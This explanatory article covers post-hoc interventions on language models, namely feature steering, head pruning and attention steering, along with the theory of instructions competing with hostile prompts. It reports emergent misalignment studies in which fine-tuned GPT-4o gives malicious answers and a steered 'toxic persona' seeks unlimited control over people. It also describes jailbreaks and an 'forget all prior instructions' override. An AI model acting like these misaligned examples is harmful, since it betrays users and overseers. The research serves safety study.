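# Post-hoc interventions on trained language models: feature steering, attention-head pruning and attention steering

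## How to change a trained model without retraining it

A post-hoc intervention changes how a trained language model behaves without training it further. It edits the calculation that turns the input into an answer, whereas developers usually correct a model by fine-tuning (training it on new examples) or prompting (changing the instructions in its input). Feature steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state. Head pruning switches off some of the units that carry information from one word to another, and attention steering increases the influence of selected parts of the prompt. All three methods act on parts of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Researchers have tried using them to reduce harmful behaviour, social bias and poor instruction following.

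### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one of these tokens to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this calculation. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

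The residual stream is the running vector for each token. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Because each output is added to the stream, an experimenter can add an extra term or leave one out without changing the other terms at that point in the sum.

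An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. From each token's residual stream a head computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. The query works roughly like a search term and the key like an index entry; the value holds what the head will copy. To find out how much token *i* should take from token *j*, the head multiplies the query of *i* with the key of *j* and divides by a constant. The result is a raw score, the attention logit $L_{ij}$. Softmax then turns the logits into weights that sum to 1:

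$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(L_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(L_{ik})}$$

Three earlier tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values using these weights, passes the average through its output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token *i*. The attention mass on a stretch of text, such as a system instruction, is the share of the head's weights that falls on it.

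Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head takes information from is separable from what it copies. The first depends on the head's queries and keys, and the second on its values and output matrix. Attention steering changes only where the head takes information from, while head pruning removes both functions.

### Sparse autoencoders and the labels on their features

A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning. One influential hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in the stream, and that using directions nearly at right angles to each other lets them represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover such directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's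 mid-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million features.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation $f_i(h)$ for each feature *i*, and most of these activations are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the residual stream *h* as a sum of the active features' directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature *i* and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and large total activation, which pushes the network to represent each token with few features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction is approximate, and Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features stayed inactive across a sample of ten million tokens.

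Features are unlabeled after training, so researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what these have in common. Often a language model writes the description. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), one model writes the description, and its score depends on how well a second model can use it to predict the feature's activity on example texts.

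Such a label describes when a feature is active, and it may not correctly predict what happens when somebody turns the feature up. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that its automatic labels capture the topic of the activating texts but not the direction of any effect, so turning up a feature labelled as being about discrimination might raise discrimination, lower it or do something less predictable. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe a feature in a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose top activating texts were all disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model produced such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the feature up did not make disclaimers more common. At a moderate strength the model began to write in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though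 only a minority of samples were fully coherent, and at double that strength the disclaimers were gone.

### Feature steering

To steer with a feature, the experimenter adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

α is the steering strength, and a negative α subtracts the feature. Most implementations apply the change at every token, including those in the user's question, but some apply it only to the tokens the model generates.

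Templeton and colleagues instead clamped the feature, setting its activation to a fixed value *v* and leaving unchanged the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This amounts to adding $(v - f(h))\,d$, so the size of the push varies from token to token. If a feature has activation 2 on one token and 0 on the next, adding with α = 10 pushes both tokens by 10, while clamping to 10 pushes the first by 8 and the second by 10. The difference matters most for suppression, because clamping a feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it was already inactive, whereas subtracting a constant pushes every token away from the feature.

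Publications do not always distinguish adding from clamping. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* describes adding a constant but, for details, cites the paper by Templeton and colleagues, who clamp. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also clamps, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add. Which method works better seems to depend on the model and the test. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model fixate on that monument, clamping produced more mentions of it than adding did, with no loss of fluency. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, had found the opposite on Gemma models.

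In the best-known example of feature steering, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic made *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model with this feature turned up, publicly available for 24 hours. It recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration showed that one feature can dominate a model's output and that the feature's label can accurately describe its effect. Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", but the demonstration did not measure what else had changed in the model.

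Steering strength is hard to set. Templeton and colleagues usually needed values outside a feature's natural range to see anything interesting, but at around a hundred times the feature's maximum activation the model tended to degenerate, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely. Strengths also aren't directly comparable between studies. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of a feature's maximum activation, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale every decoder vector to length 1 and choose α by the typical length of the residual stream, which was about 1,577 in their Qwen model and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An α of 10 is therefore a strong push in the Llama model but a negligible one in the Qwen model.

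### Head pruning

The heads in a layer each add their own term to the residual stream. Pruning gives each term a switch:

$$a = \sum_i g_i\, r_i W_i$$

In this formula, *a* is the attention block's output, $r_i$ is head *i*'s weighted average of values, $W_i$ is that head's slice of the block's output matrix, and $g_i$ is 1 if the head is kept and 0 if it is removed. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, illustrate this with a block of four heads in which the second and fourth are removed, leaving two terms in the sum. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements the $g_i$ as gates that act while the model runs, without changing any learned parameter.

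Software usually stacks the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which is faster than multiplying each head's output separately and adding the results, and is mathematically the same. To remove a head exactly, the experimenter has to set its slice to zero before that multiplication, because afterwards every number in the result mixes contributions from all the heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed the slice after the multiplication instead. To measure the effect of this mistake, Huang removed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early model, by both the right and the wrong method and recorded how performance changed on a simple copying task. The results of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

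Pruning a head correctly subtracts exactly its direct contribution. The total effect is larger and harder to predict because every later layer receives a different input. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that later components can compensate for a missing head. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, while removing both may change a great deal.

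Zero is also an unusual output for a head, and the rest of the model may never have received it in training. Some researchers therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads, so it used zeroing instead. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model is sensitive to losing the heads completely.

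### Attention steering

Attention steering leaves every head in place and changes how its weights fall. The user marks a set *S* of prompt tokens, for example an instruction, and the software adds a number *b* to their logits before softmax:

$$L'_{ij} = L_{ij} + b \quad \text{for } j \in S$$

Suppose 5% of a head's attention falls on the instruction. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the attention logit of each instruction token doubles that token's term in the softmax sum. The instruction's share rises to about 9.5% rather than 10% because the sum also grows, and the shares of all other tokens shrink slightly, by the same factor.

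Other methods change the attention weights after softmax. Multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 2 and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 gives the same result as adding ln 2 to the marked tokens' logits before softmax. Adding a fixed amount to each marked weight instead reduces the relative differences among the marked tokens. Skipping the rescaling changes the size of the head's output as well as which tokens it draws on. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) prefer to change the logits because this preserves the order of importance among the instruction's tokens and among the rest of the prompt's tokens. Their method, SpotLight, recalculates *b*, the amount added to the logits, at each step based on how much attention the instruction already gets, and applies it in all heads and layers. The earlier method PASTA makes a fixed change in heads selected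 by a prior search.

In an example from Venkateswaran and Contractor, Qwen2.5 7B was given a list of instructions, including one not to discuss investments, followed by a question about investments. The unmodified model discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum. With moderate steering it followed every instruction, but with extreme steering its answer became incoherent.

### Differences from fine-tuning and prompting

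Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, often many at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights what has changed. Feature steering and attention steering leave the weights as they are, and pruning at most deletes some. All three are reversible as long as the original weights are kept. Huang's software tests confirmed that removing the pruning code restores the model's output exactly. Prompting is just as easy to undo and needs only a text box, but it depends on how the model interprets the words, which is what fails when a model ignores an instruction.

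All three interventions require access to the model's internals. Customers of a commercial chatbot cannot prune its attention heads unless the company offers a way to do it. Feature steering also needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the right layer, which is expensive to train. Free collections such as Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope cover some open models, but their SAEs do not always match the model being steered exactly. Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used came from a model's base version, before the further training that made it an assistant. For these reasons, most of the evidence on the three methods comes from open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the gains may not carry over to frontier models.

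### What the experiments measure

Several experiments target emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. For example, a model trained on insecure code may start to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A common test for social bias is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions that show whether a model relies on stereotypes about traits such as age, gender or disability. Studies of head pruning also use HolisticBias, which compares the toxicity of a model's text across social groups.

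IFEval tests instruction following with 541 prompts. Each contains one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The score is either the share of instructions the model followed or, more strictly, the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction.

An intervention that fixes one fault may make the model worse at other tasks, so most studies also check its general performance. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

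Different kinds of evidence about these methods often conflict. A mathematical derivation can prove what an edit does to a head's attention mass, but not whether the answers improve. Experiments by a method's developers show that it can work on the tasks and at the strengths they chose. Comparisons between methods test whether a better prompt would have done as well, while stress tests change the conditions and look for off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. A replication audit tries to reproduce a published claim, ideally with a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components matched in number and location. Huang ranks the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest as correlation, information decodable from a component, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a known mechanism. For the five GPT-2 heads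 that Huang singled out, the evidence supported an intervention effect. Removing one of them cut the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for random heads. The evidence did not establish a specific causal contribution, because a larger rerun gave no good evidence that the damage was specific to copying. Removing the same heads also hurt arithmetic, a task on which the model had not got a single answer right even before the removal.

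## What theory predicts about steering attention

A few lines of algebra give the exact effect of attention steering on a head's attention mass. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory to connect this effect with instruction following, in which instructions and the rest of the prompt are rules that compete for attention.

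### Adding a constant to the logits

Take one head and one token that is gathering information, and let ψ be the attention mass on the marked span. Since $\exp(L_{ij} + B) = e^B \exp(L_{ij})$, adding a constant *B* to the logits of the marked tokens multiplies the span's unnormalised weight (its part of the softmax sum) by $e^B$. Softmax then divides everything by the new total, *Z*:

$$Z = 1 + (e^B - 1)\,\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^B \psi}{Z}$$

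Suppose a system instruction has an attention mass of 0.02 in some head, and *B* is 1.61, so $e^B$ is 5. The instruction's unnormalised weight rises to 0.10, the other tokens still have 0.98, and *Z* is 1.08. The instruction's new mass is 0.10/1.08, or 0.093. Every token outside the instruction loses about 7% of its weight, whether it belongs to an attempt to override the instruction or to the question the user wants answered.

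### Three ways to choose the constant

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all fit this formula. They differ in how large *B* is and in which heads receive it.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA. It leaves the marked tokens alone, multiplies the weights of all other tokens by a small number α, and rescales:

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & j \in S \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

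$C_i$ normalizes the weights so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the weights outside the span by α has the same effect as multiplying those inside it by 1/α, but Zhang and colleagues consider it numerically more stable. They set α to 0.01, which corresponds to a factor of 100, or a *B* of about 4.6. In the example head, this raises the instruction's attention mass from 0.02 to 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues chose the heads that receive this large change by steering one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks and ranking the heads by the resulting performance. They kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task, which left between 25 and 86 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B. The search has to be done once for each model.

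SpotLight needs no search. Venkateswaran and Contractor set a target for the attention mass, 0.1 by default, and compute *B* separately for each head and token:

$$B = \begin{cases} \log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi) & \psi < \psi_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This *B* multiplies the span's unnormalised weight by $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$, which makes it exactly $\psi_{\text{target}}$. The other tokens still have $1 - \psi$, so after normalisation

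$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi}$$

When SpotLight intervenes, ψ lies between 0 and the target, so the denominator lies between 1 and $1 + \psi_{\text{target}}$. This gives the bound that Venkateswaran and Contractor prove:

$$\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}}} \le \psi_{\text{new}} \le \psi_{\text{target}}$$

SpotLight therefore falls slightly short of its target. With a mass of 0.02 and a target of 0.1, it multiplies by 5 and reaches 0.093, whereas reaching 0.1 would take a factor of 5.44. The shortfall grows with the target. In a head that gives the instruction almost no attention, even a target close to 1 yields a mass of only about one half.

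InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting), a method from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same *B* to the instruction's logits in every head and layer, however much attention the instruction already has. They express the strength of the boost as the factor $e^B$, which they tune between 1 and 20.

The table gives the instruction's attention mass after steering in three heads that start from different values.

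| Mass before steering | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 0.1 | SpotLight, target 0.4 | InstABoost, factor 5 | InstABoost, factor 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.093 | 0.29 | 0.093 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

When the instruction's starting attention mass is 0.02, SpotLight with a target of 0.1 and InstABoost with a factor of 5 make the same change. At 0.30, SpotLight makes no change because the mass already exceeds the target, while InstABoost raises it to 0.68. At 0.001, SpotLight can make the larger change. A target of 0.4 raises the mass to 0.29, a nearly 300-fold increase in a head that normally serves another function, while a constant factor of 19 raises it only to 0.019.

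Guardieiro and colleagues attribute a failure they saw in Llama-3-8B to this forcing. They told the model to answer as if it were sad and asked how it defines art. With SpotLight at a target of 0.4, the model described its sadness and never mentioned art, whereas with InstABoost at a factor of 19, it answered the question and sounded sad. A target of 0.4 is four times SpotLight's default and lies outside the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that they searched when tuning the method for their 15-task comparison.

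The explanation is plausible, but the arithmetic supports it only for some heads. SpotLight at 0.4 takes more attention from the rest of the prompt than a constant factor of 19 only in heads where the instruction starts with less than 0.4/19, or about 0.021, of the attention. Above that threshold, the constant factor takes more. In the head that starts at 0.30, it leaves the rest of the prompt with 0.11, compared with 0.64 under SpotLight. Which method loses more context overall depends on how many heads fall on each side of the threshold and what those heads do.

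Guardieiro and colleagues argue that heads don't need to be selected, because a small constant hardly changes a head that gives the instruction negligible attention. This is true of a factor of 5, which by the same arithmetic raises attention of 0.001 to only 0.005. PASTA's factor of 100 raises it to 0.091, which may be why Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they steered every head.

Some related methods don't fit the common formula. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the instruction's keys by a number greater than 1. This multiplies the instruction tokens' logits instead of adding to them, so it increases the weight of tokens with positive logits but reduces the weight of those with negative logits.

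### Where the added attention comes from

Steering shrinks the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by the same proportion, so the unmarked token that had the most attention loses the most in absolute terms. In many heads this is the attention sink, a token (usually the first in the prompt) that receives a lot of attention but carries little content.

*Inherited Heads* (2026) measured these losses in audio language models, steering attention toward one segment of a recording. With a *B* of 5, a factor of about 148, about 41% of the attention that the segment gained came from the sink, 42% from the text prompt and only 17% from the other five segments. Taking attention from the sink may do the model little harm, in which case attention mass overstates the loss of context, but nobody has established this. The study proposes checking it by changing the sink's logit alone, but did not run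 that test. Steering also drew attention away from the tokens that individual heads rely on most. Those tokens lost at least a tenth of their attention mass in about three-quarters of cases.

Large values of *B* added almost nothing to steering accuracy in that experiment. In one model, Ultravox, accuracy was 0.987 at a *B* of 5 and 0.990 at 10,000. Once the span has nearly all of a head's attention, a larger constant can barely increase its share. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) caps *B* for a different reason, to keep the instruction from crowding out everything else.

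### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues take their model of instruction following from *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of how malicious prompts make language models break rules. *Logicbreaks* represents a prompt as a set of facts and if-then rules in propositional Horn logic, with every rule of the form "if P and Q, then R". One example uses recipes from the video game Minecraft: if I have a sheep, I can make wool; if I have wool, I can make string; if I have string and a stick, I can make a fishing rod. Following the rules means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the known facts, and repeating.

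Xue and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can apply if-then rules to a list of facts, each marked 1 (true) or 0 (false). The head gives equal attention to every rule whose conditions hold and almost none to the others, and adds up the conclusions of the applicable rules. The feedforward block then rounds values of at least 2/3 to 1 and values of at most 1/3 to 0.

Guardieiro and colleagues divide the applicable rules into *m* that come from the instruction and *k* that come from everything else, including the facts the model has already worked out. They then add *B* to the logits of the instruction's rules. The next state, before rounding, is

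$$\tilde{s}_{t+1} = s_t + \frac{\mu e^B}{D}\sum_{\text{instruction}} \beta_i + \frac{\mu}{D}\sum_{\text{other}} \beta_j + \varepsilon, \qquad D = m e^B + k$$

Here $s_t$ is the current list of facts, each β is the conclusion of one applicable rule, μ is a fixed scale, and ε is a small error caused by attention to rules that don't apply. Steering gives each instruction rule $e^B$ times the influence of each competing rule.

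To override the instruction, competing text now has to push harder. For two kinds of failure, in which the text erases a true fact or forces in an unsupported one, Guardieiro and colleagues prove that the minimum push grows by the factor

$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

This factor is *Z* again, since the instruction's attention mass before steering is m/(m + k) when all applicable rules get equal attention. If 2 of 100 applicable rules come from the instruction, its mass is 0.02, and steering with a factor of 5 raises the required push by only 8%. If 30 of the 100 do, the same steering makes the required push 2.2 times as large. The factor approaches $e^B$ only when instruction rules make up most of the applicable rules, and it falls toward 1 when *k* is much larger than *m*. Because every completed step adds to *k*, the theory predicts that a constant *B* protects less as the output gets longer.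 SpotLight raises its constant as the instruction's share shrinks, but its *Z* can never exceed 1 plus the target, so it is at most 1.1 at the default setting.

A different bound applies when competing text cancels an instruction rule, which is the failure closest to a user talking a model out of its system prompt. The push must then be at least

$$e^B - \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \bar\varepsilon\right)\frac{D}{\mu}$$

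where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error. Set μ to 100 and ignore the error. With 2 instruction rules among 100, the minimum push rises from 0.67 without steering to 4.64 with a factor of 5, because steering strengthens the very rule that the text is trying to cancel. This is far more protection than the 8% for the other two failures. It disappears when *k* is very large, since the instruction's own contribution is then too diluted to establish anything, even without an attack.

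### The predicted loss of context

Useful context also consists of competing rules. If the instruction is to answer sadly and the user asks about art, the answer should draw on both, but steering weakens every rule outside the instruction by the factor *Z*. Protecting against erased and forced facts therefore weakens helpful text by the same factor as hostile text, whatever the choice of *B*.

The rounding step makes this loss abrupt. With μ at 100 and 100 applicable rules, one context rule contributes 1 to its conclusion when there is no steering. Steering by a factor of 5 lowers this to 0.93 if 2 of the rules come from the instruction, and the conclusion still rounds to true. If 30 of them do, the contribution drops to 0.45 and the model no longer draws the conclusion. Guardieiro and colleagues prove more generally that the model keeps applying all the intended rules as long as μ/D minus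 the error is at least 2/3. They also require *B* to be smaller than the gap in logits between rules that apply and rules that don't, because otherwise the model would begin to act on instructions whose conditions are not met.

They offer another theorem to explain why SpotLight loses context, but its proof assumes that the instruction's mass after steering is at least the target. Venkateswaran and Contractor's bound shows that the mass is at most the target whenever SpotLight intervenes. Replacing the target in the theorem with the lower bound, target/(1 + target), makes the argument valid but weaker. At a target of 0.4, the original proof supposes that at least 40% of all attention goes to the instruction. With the correction, SpotLight can take up to 29% of the attention on the other rules. In the example with μ at 100, a context rule would still contribute at least 0.71, enough to establish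 its conclusion. The theory allows for the loss of context seen with SpotLight, but it doesn't show that using a target must cause more loss than using a constant factor.

### A test on a small trained model

Guardieiro and colleagues tested these predictions on a model that had learned rule-following from data. They reused the set-up of Xue and colleagues, who reduced GPT-2 to one layer and one head and trained it to apply 32 random rules for three steps. They then appended hostile text in the model's own numerical encoding and repeated it until the model failed.

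As *B* increased, it took more repetitions to make the model forget a fact or skip a rule. Forcing in arbitrary facts never worked reliably, even without steering. Repetition instead made the model's output depend less and less on its input, and a larger *B* slowed this. On inputs with no hostile text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% without steering to 99.3% when *B* was 2.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 12.

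The results on hostile text agree with the theory, and the model tested has nearly the same design as the one in the theorems. The accuracy figure is weaker evidence that steering spares useful context, because the ordinary inputs in this task contain only the 32 rules and one starting fact. They have no other context for the rules to crowd out, and the theory predicts no loss for such inputs at any permitted *B*.

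### From the theory to real language models

Xue and colleagues call the link between their theory and large language models "only correlational". Their evidence includes 15 handwritten prompts for Llama-3-8B, each containing a rule. One rule told the model to claim that it knows only about regular potatoes when asked about sweet potatoes. When they added a sentence telling the model to forget all prior instructions, attention to the rule dropped in most layers. This fits the idea that hostile text works by drawing attention away from rules, but the drop in attention could also accompany the failure to follow a rule without causing it.

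The proofs require every applicable rule to have the same logit and every other rule to have a much lower one. Heads in real models also attend to sinks, nearby words and punctuation, and a rule in a real prompt is spread over many tokens. Nobody can count *m* and *k* for such a prompt, so the theory can't be used to choose a safe value of *B*. Many instructions are also hard to write as Horn rules, because the logic has no "for all" or "there exists", and a request for a warm tone is not a set of facts to derive. The theory covers only rules stated in the prompt, so it doesn't predict what happens when a steered instruction conflicts with something the model learned in safety training.

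Attention mass is also an incomplete measure of influence. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) break down the next token's score into contributions from each prompt token through each head. Each contribution depends on the attention weight multiplied by how far the prompt token's value vector, once the head has processed it, points toward the next token. A head can place a large attention mass on an instruction but copy nothing relevant from it. Zeng and colleagues therefore scale the value vectors, which changes one token's contribution in a head without reducing the contributions of other tokens.

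Steering still had side effects when it avoided the competition for attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng and colleagues compared scaling the values only in heads where the conflicting text outweighed the instruction with scaling them in every head. Steering every head improved compliance by at most 1.4 percentage points, but it raised the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. The single-layer theory does not account for this kind of failure. In a deep model, a change in one layer alters the queries, keys and values of every later layer, and errors can carry over from each generated token to the next.

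Kang and Kim address this problem by checking the output instead of the attention. At each step, their method accepts the steered model's most likely token only if the unsteered model also gives it a reasonable probability relative to that of its own most likely token. Otherwise, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered model.

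## Experiments that steer sparse features to reduce misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for feature steering because researchers can produce it by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of bad advice or insecure code, then compare the result with the original model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI induced it in GPT-4o and looked for the SAE features behind the change.

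The experimenters defined misalignment narrowly. An answer had to show an intent to harm or control people, or promote illegal or unethical acts; a wish for more power did not count by itself. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 on a written rubric, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. When an answer was incoherent, they sampled a new one.

### Comparing a model before and after bad fine-tuning

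Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to find out what differs inside them. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They then made nine misaligned models by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or on obviously wrong advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Their search went as follows:

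1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature *i* they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

2. They averaged this difference over the nine misaligned models, ranked the features by it and kept the top 1,000.
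3. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o at a fixed steering strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations at that layer, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40 they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and chose the highest one at which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

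The comparison between features is fair because each one is steered as strongly as the cap on incoherence allows.

Ranking features by how much their activity rose during fine-tuning, as in step 2, would not have been enough to find the ones that most affect misalignment. Wang and colleagues number each feature by this rank. The most effective feature is number 10, and another of the ten most effective is number 573. A rise in activity is only a correlation, so steps 3 and 4 use steering to test whether each feature affects misalignment.

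The experimenters used the same 44 prompts to select the features and to measure their effect, so the selected features' scores are probably slightly too high. Steering in the opposite direction is a partial check, because it tests whether the features can reduce misalignment in a misaligned model, whereas the search mainly selected them for causing misalignment in a well-behaved one.

### The "toxic persona" feature

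On web text, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules. Wang and colleagues suspected that it responds particularly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without scruples. They tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. The feature's peak activation separated the character-playing jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the feature represents a character with consistent traits, and named it the "toxic persona".

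Turning this feature up in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoon villain. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning the feature down in the misaligned models made malicious answers less common. The other nine features also worked in both directions. Several of them concern sarcasm, including one that activates on long passages of mock advice.

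The ten features differ in the misbehaviour they produce. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. The fine-tuned models also differed from one another, and no single feature exactly reproduced the misbehaviour of any of them. Turning down one feature may therefore leave some of the misbehaviour in place.

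To find out why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen a feature for villains, Wang and colleagues turned up this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model then predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Strengthening the feature is thus a quick way for fine-tuning to reduce error on wrong advice, but it also brings out the character's other behaviors. Some evidence that doesn't depend on the SAE also supports this account. After the team used reinforcement learning to reward insecure code in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

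### A cheaper repair

The same paper describes a much simpler remedy. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps, or about 120 examples (elsewhere the paper gives this as 200 or "a few hundred"), 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

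By comparison, the SAE used for steering needed 136 billion tokens of training. A developer who knows that a model is misaligned in this way and has some clean data has little reason to steer it. Wang and colleagues used steering to find out which features matter, and they don't present it as a remedy. The mitigations they study are detecting the problem early, checking the training data and fine-tuning again.

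After 180 steps of the second round of fine-tuning, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed more active than in the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while data from the same field reverses more of the original damage.

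### A replication on four open models

GPT-4o's weights and OpenAI's SAE are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, University of Bonn, 2026) used the same approach on four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing these copies better isolates the effect of the harmful advice than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because changes caused by the subject matter appear in both copies and cancel out.

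To measure misalignment, they sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o-mini rate every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35.00% of the time. For those trained on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

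Steering one feature at one strength took up to five hours on Gemma 3, so Vetter and colleagues could not feasibly steer a thousand features per model. They read the labels of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, and picked about 30 per model that sounded relevant. Among the chosen features, those that rose had labels about jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, while those that fell had labels about refusal, safety warnings or empathy.

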